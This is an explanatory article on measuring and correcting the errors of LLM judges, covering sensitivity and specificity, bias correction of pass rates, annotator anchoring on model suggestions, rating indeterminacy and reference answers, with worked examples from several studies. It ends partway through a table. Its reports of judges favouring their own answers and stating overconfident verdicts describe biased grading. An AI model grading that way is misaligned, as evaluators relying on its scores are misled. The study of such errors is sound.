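# Using human labels and outside data to calibrate LLM judges

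## What does an LLM judge's score measure, and why does it need correcting?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the outputs of other models. Evaluators use one when a task, such as writing a summary or answering a legal question, has no single correct wording that a simple program could match, and when paying people to read every output would cost too much. A typical evaluation collects several hundred or several thousand outputs from one model (the evaluated model), has the judge pass or fail each one, and reports the share that passed, which is the raw judge score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that evaluations typically report this score without stating its uncertainty.

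The raw score measures how often the judge approves of outputs, but readers want to know how often the outputs are good. The two differ when the judge makes mistakes that do not cancel out. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies measurement theory to LLM judges. The theory distinguishes random error, which makes results vary between runs, from systematic error, which biases them. Rerunning a judge reveals only random error, so consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gave almost the same verdicts on every rerun but strongly favoured answers in one position in the prompt.

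### How judges grade, and against what

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts judges by how many candidates they see at once. In single (or point-wise) grading, the judge reads one output and returns a verdict or a rating. In pairwise grading, it reads two and picks the better one, and the evaluation reports a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred a given model. The arithmetic below uses single pass/fail grading, the simplest case, but it also applies to win rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a raw win rate has the same bias as a raw pass rate, because it estimates how often the judge prefers a model rather than how often people do.

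An LLM judge's score can be wrong only if there is a correct answer to compare it with. For some tasks, that answer is a checkable fact. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) labelled answers to school mathematics problems by matching the final number and labelled code by running its unit tests, so the labels didn't depend on anyone's opinion. For other tasks, the correct answer is a human verdict. Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two anonymous models answered better, has nothing to check the votes against, so Lee and colleagues define true accuracy as the share of outputs that people would call correct.

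Many evaluations fall between these extremes, with people deciding whether a free-text answer matches a known fact. Their decisions can be nearly as reliable as a mechanical check. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), three people marked answers to trivia questions and agreed with their own majority vote 98.5% of the time. But Chehbouni and colleagues argue that human ratings of qualities such as fluency often rest on vague or missing definitions, so a judge can correlate well with ratings that are themselves doubtful. Correction moves a judge's score towards the human labels but cannot improve the labels.

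### Three meanings of "calibrate"

The literature uses one word for three different repairs, and a judge can need one of them without the others.

In one sense of the word, a judge that states probabilities is calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives 0.8 are correct. Afrin and Shihab stress that this depends on the mix of tasks as well as the judge, and that it is independent of ranking, because any strictly increasing rescaling of the probabilities changes the calibration but keeps the answers in the same order. Good ranking is therefore no evidence of good calibration. A judge can also be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell good answers from bad ones, for example if it gives 0.7 to every answer on a task where 70% of answers are correct. In practice, the usual fault is overconfidence. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2025 paper, found that the stated confidence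 of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 clustered between 90% and 100%, while their accuracy was well below that.

In a second sense, calibrating a judge means mapping its scale onto the human one. This is useful when, for example, a judge's ratings rise and fall with people's but are consistently lower. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the example of a judge that scores 0.3 points too low, whose correlation with people is 0.95 but whose chance-corrected agreement with them is only 0.45. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends running each new judge on 32 fixed items that already have human scores, then matching the judge's mean and spread to the human ones. If the judge averages 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and people average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, then a judge's score of 4.6, one deviation above its mean, becomes 4.3. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026)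 matches percentiles instead, treating ratings as ordered grades whose spacing means little. Both methods match only the overall distribution of scores, so a judge could match the human distribution exactly and still give the high scores to the wrong outputs.

The third meaning is correcting an average. The evaluator wants to know the true pass rate and leaves individual verdicts unchanged. The Rogan–Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference (PPI) both do this by using a small human-labelled sample to remove the judge's error from the average. The rest of this section is mostly about where that error comes from.

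### Measuring a judge's errors

Suppose people have labelled 200 outputs, 100 as good and 100 as bad. The judge passes 90 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones.

The judge's sensitivity, the share of truly good outputs that it passes, is 90/100 = 0.9. Its specificity, the share of truly bad outputs that it fails, is 70/100 = 0.7. Youden's J is their sum minus one, or 0.6. A judge that passes outputs at random has a J of 0, and a perfect judge has a J of 1.

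Raw agreement is the share of outputs that the judge and people grade the same way, here (90 + 70)/200 = 0.80. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. People pass 50% of the outputs and the judge passes 60%, so if both graded at random at those rates, they would both pass 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of outputs and both fail 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, for an agreement of 0.50. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

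Chance agreement matters in real data. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objectively correct choices, Norman and colleagues measured 66.7% agreement for GPT-4o but a kappa of only 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, reached 95.6% and 0.88. The same paper reports gaps of 34 to 41 points between agreement and kappa on the older MT-Bench, but its agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, so those gaps probably reflect both chance and a difference in what is counted. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, cites a dataset with 0.80 agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

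Kappa also has a weakness, which is that it can change with the mix of good and bad outputs even when the judge stays the same. Suppose the same judge is given 180 good outputs and 20 bad ones, and now passes 162 of the good and 6 of the bad. Agreement rises to 0.88, kappa falls to 0.47, and J stays at 0.6. This is why Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer J for choosing between judges.

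They give an example in which the choice of measure determines which judge looks better. Two judges looked for policy violations in 1,000 outputs, of which 8.3% were real violations. Judge B agreed with the correct labels more often than Judge A (90% against 85%), largely because it rarely flagged anything, but A had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). By the same counts, Judge A flagged 19.6% of the outputs and Judge B flagged 11.6%, so A's raw score was further from the true rate even though A was better at separating violations from acceptable outputs. J measures how much information the verdicts carry, so a high J doesn't guarantee that the uncorrected total is close to the true one.

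A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, captures the true value 95% of the time. If a judge passes 600 of 1,000 outputs, the standard interval around its score of 0.60 runs from about 0.57 to 0.63. Error rates need intervals too. A sensitivity of 0.9 measured on 100 good outputs has an interval from roughly 0.84 to 0.96.

### From error rates to the raw score

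Write θ for the true pass rate, q1 for sensitivity and q0 for specificity. An output can receive a pass in two ways. It is good, with probability θ, and the judge recognises it, with probability q1. Or it is bad, with probability 1 − θ, and the judge lets it through, with probability 1 − q0. Adding the two routes gives the expected raw score:

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. It comes from older work on medical screening tests, where the same problem arises in estimating how many people have a disease.

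Lee and colleagues work through a judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, the judge of the example above. For a model that is right half the time, p = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. The judge has added ten points. Other true pass rates give:

| True pass rate θ | Expected raw score p | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | +0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
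| 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The judge's average score is too high when θ is below 0.75 and too low when θ is above it. A weaker model produces more bad outputs, so the judge has more chances to pass a bad output and fewer to fail a good one. The two kinds of mistake balance at θ = (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1), which here is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. At that point the average is right, although the judge is still wrong about 15% of the outputs, half of them wrongly passed and half wrongly failed.

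A judge therefore has no single bias to subtract, since it can be lenient toward one model and harsh toward another. Thakur and colleagues observed something similar with a small judge, Gemma 2B, which scored some models higher than humans did and others much lower. The formula would produce such a reversal even with constant error rates, though their data don't show whether that was the cause. They also found that judges with more than 90% agreement could miss the human score by over 10 points, and that even the best judges missed it by up to 5.

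Collecting more outputs does not correct the raw score. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 outputs narrows the interval around 0.60 to about 0.59 to 0.61, which leaves the true value of 0.50 even further outside it. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates. At all but a few of those rates, the ordinary 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate.

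The judge's errors also shrink the measured differences between models. The formula can be rearranged as a straight line, p = J·θ + (1 − q0), so the measured difference between two models is J times the true difference. With J = 0.6, a real gain of 10 points looks like 6. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject knowledge test, Fiedler measured values of J from 0.67 for one judge on mathematics down to 0.09 for another on biology, where a 10-point gain would look like about 1.

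A straight line with a positive slope shrinks the differences between models but cannot reorder them, as real judges do. Lee and colleagues ranked six Chatbot Arena models by raw win rate on 100 random subsets of the data. The ranking matched the human one on 86 subsets with GPT-4.1 as the judge and on none with Gemini-3-Flash. The judge's error rates must therefore have differed between models, which is a harder problem than the one the formula describes.

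### A case from fire-safety law

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of legal question answering on South Korean fire-safety regulations, with real questions from a government petition portal and official answers from the National Fire Agency. The judge, GPT-4o, was given the question, the official answer and a model's answer, and returned 1 if the model's answer was factually correct and sufficiently complete, or 0 otherwise. To check the judge, two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's own answers to the questions by hand. They agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.88.

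| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge passes 62.1% of the answers and people pass 72.0%, a shortfall of almost ten points, even though the two agree on 88.3% of answers. Many evaluations would report that level of agreement as proof that the judge works. From the table, sensitivity is 61.2/72.0 = 0.85 and specificity is 27.1/28.0 = 0.97. The judge's pass rate is too low because nearly all of its mistakes are failing answers that people pass, and it makes too few of the opposite mistake to offset them. J is 0.82 and kappa between the judge and people is 0.74, so by most standards the judge is good.

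With these error rates, the crossover is about 0.18, so the judge would understate the pass rate of any model that people pass more often than that. A model with a true rate of 40% would score about 36%, and its 32-point deficit to GPT-4o would appear as 26 points, if the judge's error rates were the same for both models' answers.

GPT-4o's errors were mostly wrongful failures, even though it was grading its own answers. Chae and colleagues trace most of these failures to short official answers, because the judge tended to mark an answer wrong when it gave more specific detail than the official one. The few wrongful passes went mainly to generic answers that left out a necessary detail, such as the responsible ministry. Both patterns concern how the judge used the information it was given, which an evaluator could try to change directly.

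### Where outside information can enter

Outside information can enter the judging process at three points. First, an evaluator can prompt the judge with a reference answer, a scoring guide, examples that people have already graded, search results, or the output of a test run. Second, developers can train the judge on human verdicts to change how it grades. Li and colleagues organise their survey of methods around these two approaches, prompting and tuning. Third, after grading, an evaluator can use a labelled sample to rescale the judge's scores or correct their average.

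Showing and tuning aim to raise q1 and q0. Correcting the average leaves both unchanged and uses them to estimate θ from p. Lee and colleagues describe improving the judge and correcting its scores as complementary, since a better judge leaves less to correct and any remaining error still biases the average. All three methods need human labels, or a mechanical check where the task allows one, because an evaluator otherwise can't measure q1 and q0 or tell whether a new prompt or training has changed them.

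## What kinds of human annotation are needed, and can they be trusted?

Pass/fail labels are enough to measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity. Other kinds of annotation can give the judge something to compare an answer with or explain where its verdicts go wrong.

| Annotation | What it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written reference answer | Comparing any model's output with a checked answer | How often the judge is wrong |
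| Pass/fail verdict | Sensitivity, specificity and a corrected pass rate | How good or bad an output is |
| Rating, such as 1 to 5 | Matching the judge's scale to people's; a corrected average | What each grade means, unless the instructions define it |
| Pairwise preference | A corrected win rate | Whether either output is acceptable |
| Marked error with a reason | Finding what the judge misses and rewriting its prompt | How errors add up to a score |
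| Rubric item (a question about one requirement) | Separate error rates for each requirement | How the requirements combine into a verdict |

An expert writes a reference answer once per question, and it can then be used to grade every model that answers that question. Reference answers don't replace labels, though. In the fire-safety study, Chae and colleagues had an official answer to every question but still had to grade outputs by hand to discover that the judge was failing too many of them.

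Written reasons are most useful when someone has to fix the judge. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* describes a tool that writes mottos and picks colours for companies. In its sample data, a person fails a bright yellow palette for a cosmetic dentist because yellow suggests stained teeth. Without that reason, the developer would have to guess what to add to the judge's prompt.

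Ratings carry more information than verdicts but are easier to misread. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) compared scores from three LLM judges and two people for how well pairs of entries matched. Over all pairs, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.92 with the human average. Among the matching pairs alone, with prompts that revealed the label, the correlation was only 0.23 to 0.41. The people gave matching pairs an average score of 9.8 and the others about 1.9, so the high overall correlation probably reflects the easy distinction between the two groups more than any finer judgement.

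Human annotators and the judge also need the same instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how three later papers used SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while viewing five summaries at once. The later papers had their judges rate summaries one at a time or compare two, on scales as different as 1–3 and 1–100, and one paper gave its judge no definition of fluency. If such a judge disagrees with the human ratings, the cause could be the judge or the changed instructions.

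### Who should label

Who should label depends on whose opinion the score is supposed to predict. A score for clinical accuracy should predict what clinicians would conclude, and a score for helpfulness what users would. Careful non-experts are enough when the task is only to match an answer against a known one. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) used three undergraduates for this kind of task, and they made 10,800 annotations in total and seldom disagreed.

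Experts are scarce in many fields where accuracy matters most. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) evaluated an AI coach for students of dental hygiene, a field whose teaching programmes are already short of staff. They had no expert grades, and the end of this section describes how they worked without them.

Crowdworkers are easier to recruit, but an evaluator has to check that they understood the task. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, paid workers to tag quotes from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. In a trial with at least 15 workers per quote, agreement was low to medium. The researchers turned the few tags on which nearly everyone had agreed into comprehension questions for the main study, and workers failed 11.6% of them. Some of the disagreement therefore came from workers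 who hadn't understood the task, but the researchers attribute much of it to the themes being open to interpretation.

### Labelling without sight of the judge's verdict

People who see a model's verdict before giving their own tend to adopt it. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with 410 workers and more than 7,000 annotations. Five people tagged each quote. Some worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted. A majority of workers applied 40% of GPT-4's tags when they saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did.

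Labels made this way raise the model's measured score. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text, although its tags were the same in both cases. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses tags or adds wrong ones. The suggestions also increased the number of quotes tagged "basing decisions on data" from 4 to 19 out of 200. An evaluator who used such labels to correct a judge's average would be moving it towards a figure that a model had already influenced. High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out this problem, because, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, showing everyone the same suggestion also raises agreement.

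Suggestions are usually shown to save time, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers took 54 seconds per annotation unaided and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although they may have spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found that suggestions saved time. Two annotators checked a model's emotion labels on 40 text fragments and then labelled without seeing the model's answers, which took about 50% longer and lowered agreement with the model only slightly. The researchers went back to showing the labels. Two people and 40 fragments are too few to outweigh the larger experiment, and the annotators may have picked up the model's habits in the first round. However, Schroeder and colleagues tested only crowdworkers on subjective themes, so experts might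 resist suggestions better.

Blind labelling is simple to arrange. For *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a person labelled 400 claims that a Claude judge had already graded. The screen hid the judge's label, its reasoning and the name of the model that made the claim, and the researchers shuffled the claims so that their order gave no hints. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a compromise in which annotators saw the model's output only after recording their own first judgement. The model found some examples that people had overlooked, so showing its output afterwards is useful. Evaluators who do this should keep the first, blind labels, because those give a fair measure of the judge's errors.

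### Combining several labels

Human labellers make mistakes, but a majority vote removes many of them. If three labellers each label 80% of outputs correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. A correct verdict from the judge is counted as an error wherever the majority label is wrong. If half the outputs are good and the final labels are right 90% of the time, a tenth of the outputs labelled good are actually bad. A perfect judge would fail those, so its measured sensitivity would be 0.9 instead of 1.

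*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes accuracy against the majority vote as a traditional way to score a judge on pass/fail and other fixed categories. For ratings, researchers usually average the annotators' scores. The rule for combining labels can greatly change the measured agreement, even when the workers and the model stay the same. When Schroeder and colleagues counted a tag as correct if three of five unaided workers had applied it, the overlap with GPT-4's tags was 40%. Requiring four workers reduced the overlap to 24%, and requiring all five reduced it to 8%.

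In adjudication, another person, usually more expert, settles the disputed items. In *WhoSaidIt*, an expert relabelled a set of items selected for disagreement, following refined guidelines, and the researchers used these labels as the reference. An adjudicator can correct careless labels and apply one reading of an unclear instruction to every case.

Adjudicating only the disputed items can also bias the result. If those are the items on which people and the judge gave different pass/fail verdicts, every label the adjudicator changes turns a disagreement into an agreement. Measured agreement can then only go up, even if the adjudicator tosses a coin. Outputs that people and the judge both got wrong never reach the adjudicator. An evaluator can guard against this by mixing in a random sample of undisputed outputs and hiding the judge's verdicts from the adjudicator.

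Voting and adjudication both assume that each output has one right label. For many tasks that isn't true.

### When competent raters disagree

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines questions that a careful person could reasonably answer in more than one way. Whether a comment is toxic, for example, can depend on context that the rater doesn't have. Most evaluations use forced choice, in which the rater must pick a single option. Raters can instead mark every option they consider defensible, and the paper calls the marked options a response set. For a yes/no question, the response set can be "yes", "no" or both.

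Suppose ten people must say whether each of three comments is toxic, and the evaluator also finds out which answers each person would accept.

| | Voted "toxic" | Voted "not toxic" | Voted "not toxic" but would accept "toxic" | Total accepting "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Comment 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Comment 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

Majority vote labels all three comments "not toxic", even though annotators were unanimous only on comment 1. Keeping the vote shares distinguishes comment 1 from the other two, but comments 2 and 3 still have identical shares.

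Suppose a website wants to hide any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic. It should hide only comment 3. A judge that lets every comment through matches the majority vote on all three, while a judge that flags only comment 3 matches it on two. An evaluator who chose the judge by agreement with the majority would pick the first one, which fails to hide comment 3.

The vote on comment 3 is also partly arbitrary. Four people accept only "toxic", three accept only "not toxic", and three accept either. Those three happened to choose "not toxic" when forced. If they had chosen the other way, the vote would have been 7 to 3 for "toxic" with nobody's opinion changed. In general,

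share voting "not toxic" = share accepting only "not toxic" + f × share accepting both

where f is the fraction of undecided raters who choose "not toxic" when forced. A 60% vote fits a group in which 60% accept only "not toxic" and nobody is undecided. It also fits one in which 30% accept only "not toxic", 30% accept both and f is 1. The votes alone can't show which group the evaluator has.

The paper's general model also accounts for carelessness. The distribution of forced votes is O = F(Eθ), where θ is the distribution of response sets that raters would give after careful thought, E mixes in their lapses of attention, and F turns each set into a single choice. Collecting more labels per output helps with lapses, but not with the effect of forcing a single choice.

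#### How much the choice of judge suffers

The problem would matter less if people and judges broke ties in the same way. Guerdan and colleagues describe tie-breaking with β, the probability that a rater who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For comment 3, β is 3/6, or 0.5. They measured β for LLM judges by prompting them in both formats, ten times per item. For the fluency of SummEval summaries, β ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 depending on the judge.

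They then tested whether choosing judges by the usual agreement measures yields good ones, using 11 rating tasks from existing datasets that cover properties such as factual consistency, relevance and toxicity. For each measure, they took the judge that scored best and compared it with the best available judge for each of two practical jobs: deciding which outputs to block, and estimating what share of outputs have some property.

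The first version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), used five LLMs to rate toxicity and reported that judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed as much as 34% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The published version covers nine commercial LLMs and puts the largest loss at 31%. In a version with eight judges, the same judge was best on both Cohen's kappa and estimation error for SNLI, so forced choice did no harm on that task. For SummEval fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one agreement measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

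The datasets contained only forced votes from people, so the researchers had to simulate the human response sets. They chose values of β within the range they had measured for the judges and used the same value for every item in a task. The size of the loss depends on these choices, and real raters could resemble the judges more or less than the researchers assumed. The argument that forced votes lose information doesn't depend on the simulation, because it follows from the equation above.

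Guerdan and colleagues' advice depends on what the evaluator can still change. The best option is to remove the ambiguity from the task, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters when to use it. If that isn't possible, raters should mark every defensible answer, and the evaluator should compare the share of raters who accept each option with the equivalent share for the judge. An evaluator who already has forced votes can collect both kinds of rating on a small subset and use them to estimate F. In the experiments, 100 such paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing F exactly. If only forced votes are available, the evaluator should compare the judge's distribution of answers with the full distribution of human votes rather than with the majority vote. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the judge's worked best for this comparison, and its disadvantage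 stayed small until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

This affects correction as well as the choice of judge. Guerdan and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference treats the human label as the truth. If raters had to pick one label for ambiguous outputs, the method will correct the judge's average towards however they happened to break ties.

### Assessing judges without labels

Some researchers conclude that human labels are too unreliable to be the standard for assessing LLM judges. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that annotators agreed only 66% of the time in one well-known dataset and 63% in another. They add that people overlook errors in long answers and favour answers that match their own false beliefs. Their alternative, SAGE, tests whether a judge's preferences are coherent, which requires no labels.

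SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each. The answers come from models of very different ability in the easy version, while in the hard version they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and are close in quality. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs for which the judge changes its preference when the answers swap places. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has violations even if the order of the answers never affects its verdicts.

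The most consistent of 13 LLMs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was unstable on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones. GPT-5-Chat was unstable on 44% of the hard pairs and Llama 3.1 8B on 57%. The ranking measure adds less than it seems to, because each unstable pair forces at least one change. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 4.1 changes per hard question, and instability alone accounts for at least 3.75 of them. Instability fell by 16% when the judge wrote one rubric per question and applied it to every pair.

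Feng and colleagues estimate that a full SAGE run costs under $7 and takes less than an hour, while people would need about 100 days and $82,000 to make the same comparisons. SAGE results also predict accuracy to some degree. Models that were less consistent on SAGE tended to make more errors on two benchmarks with correct answers, with rank correlations of about 0.8 for LLMBar and 0.88 to 0.89 for RewardBench 2. But these benchmarks are labelled data, and LLMBar's labels come from human annotators, so validating SAGE still requires labels.

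Feng and colleagues applied the same measures to people and found instability of 15% on easy pairs and 33% on hard ones, which they read as a sign that human judgement is fragile. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so these figures measure how often people disagree with one another, while the LLM figures measure how often a model disagrees with itself. The 33% for people is therefore not comparable with the 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The answers in the hard pairs were also similar in quality by design, so some of the disagreement may be the legitimate kind that Guerdan and colleagues describe.

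A more basic objection is that SAGE, like rerunning a judge, can miss systematic error. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect score on both SAGE measures. Contradictions still prove that some verdicts are wrong, so they are useful for rejecting judges. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small judges with the average rating of nine people. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score on all three runs for 97.3% of responses, but its correlation with the human average was only 0.275. Qwen2.5-7B was less consistent, at 92.3%, and had a higher correlation, though still only 0.340.

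The dental hygiene study also screens judges without labels, but DeShong and colleagues do so because they consider expert grades too expensive to use on poor candidates, not because they consider them too noisy. Their procedure looks for missing or invalid scores, compares three judges that run on local computers with two commercial ones, tests whether judges favour models from their own family, and checks whether a different judge would change the final choice. Experts would then grade the outputs of whichever model remains.

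The five judges scored 1,200 answers from two small coaching models on seven qualities. A local judge passed if, on at least four qualities, its rank correlation with the commercial judges was not detectably lower than their correlation with each other. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it met this correlation requirement on six qualities, and Granite-4.2-30B met it on only one. The requirement was not demanding, since the correlation between the two commercial judges ranged from 0.34 for safety to 0.58 for correctness.

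The checks exposed problems, including answers from one coaching model, Qwen3-8B, that ran on into repeated or unrelated text until they hit the length limit, but they could not settle which judge was right. For Qwen3-8B's answers after training on the full dataset, the judges' average correctness scores ranged from 0.70 (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 0.96 (Granite-4.2-30B). GPT-6.1 Sol also reported invented claims in 39% of these answers, while no other judge reported them in more than 20%. GPT-6.1 Sol may have caught errors that the others missed, or flagged errors that weren't there. DeShong and colleagues leave that question to the expert stage, which they have not yet carried out. They plan to have experts grade without seeing any judge's scores, and to consider a judge good enough if it agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other.

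## Does showing the judge a reference answer fix its verdicts?

When judges disagree about whether an answer is correct, as the five in the dental hygiene study did, a checked reference answer can resolve the disagreement without a person grading every output. The evaluator puts the reference in the judge's prompt, and the judge decides whether the output matches it, which is usually much easier than deciding whether the output is true. The improvement is large for questions with one right answer, but the verdicts then depend on the quality of the reference and on whether the judge follows it.

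### What the judge sees

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) uses typical prompts. The judge receives the question, the reference and the model's answer, each between labelled markers. The prompt includes a statement that the reference "is always correct" and instructions to compare the two answers, point out any mistakes and finish with a verdict of correct or incorrect. In the version without a reference, the judge gives the same kind of verdict from the question and answer alone. In pairwise grading, the prompt includes the reference beside both answers.

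Some prompts also define what counts as a match. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) gave the judge a tolerance with each reference answer, 1% for a figure looked up in a single paper and 5% for a median over many papers. An answer of 16.2 against a reference of 16.5 is off by 1.8%, so it passes as a median but fails as a lookup. Without the rule, the judge would have to choose its own tolerance.

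Other prompts allow partial credit. *Judge's Verdict* had 54 models score answers 0, 2 or 4 for how closely they matched a reference. Each model scored every answer with two prompts that presented the texts in different orders, and the two scores were averaged. Of the 54 models, 27 agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another, or better. Newer models were not reliably better. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had the highest correlation with human scores (0.88), while gpt-5-chat came 33rd (0.81).

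### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reported that a model that had answered a question incorrectly could still grade other answers to it accurately after seeing the reference answer. Krumdick and colleagues measured this effect using questions hard enough that the judges often answered them incorrectly.

Nine financial analysts wrote the 160 questions in the researchers' test, BFF-Bench, which are arranged in 80 two-part conversations. Each question has a fully worked reference answer. One question is how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts at the end of December, nine months in. In the reference answer, nine months of the $10,500 yearly expense comes to $7,875, and subtracting the $3,000 already paid leaves $4,875 to record as owed. Writing and checking each question with its answer took about an hour. The researchers added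 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older, widely used test.

To build the VERDICTS dataset, six models answered all 200 questions, and three people labelled each of the 1,200 responses "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". All three agreed on "correct" or "incorrect" for 54% of the responses. *No Free Labels* set aside another 14% because the labellers reached no consensus or mostly chose "not sure". In the released data, for example, GPT-4o's explanation of how to compute the standard deviation of a two-stock portfolio has one "incorrect" label and two "not sure" labels.

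Five of the six models then served as judges. People had also graded each judge's own answers, which made it possible to separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and the human labels in pairwise grading.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Judge's answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
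| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o judged answers well on questions it could answer itself and poorly on the rest. A reference written by an expert nearly closed that gap. Having GPT-4o write its own reference first takes no human time, but it helped only on questions GPT-4o answered correctly. On the questions it got wrong, GPT-4o compared both answers with its own incorrect one, and kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16.

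A reference can also make up for a weaker judge. When grading one response at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references had a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.47 for the much more capable GPT-4o without them. Expert references also reduced self-preference. On average, the judges passed more wrong answers when grading their own responses than when grading other models' responses, but the difference was smaller with an expert reference than with none.

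Two features of the experiment favour a judge that sees the reference. Every pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer, so the judge never had to choose between two bad ones. The labellers also used the same expert references and were told to treat them as correct even if they spotted an error. A judge with the reference therefore had the same information as the labellers, while a judge without it was marked wrong if it rightly accepted an answer that differed from a faulty reference. This probably happened rarely, because the analysts had checked the references, but small errors remain. One reference printed in the paper gives $183,160,000 divided by $550,750,000 as 33.24% instead of 33.26%, though this error would not matter because the grading instructions allowed for rounding.

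### Results for newer judges

Krumdick and colleagues revised their paper in April 2026, but all five of its judges date from 2024. Newer models can answer more of the questions that GPT-4o couldn't, so they should need a reference less often. They still need one for questions beyond their knowledge, as Han and colleagues found with Claude Opus 5.5, a current model from Anthropic.

Their test has 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, which are made from a family of crystals. Many of the questions ask for a count, a median or a trend across published experiments, and the researchers computed the reference answers from 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller open models judged the answers with and without the reference. The sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J below follow from the error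 rates in the paper.

| Judge | Reference shown? | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Raw judge score (true rate 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 23.0% |
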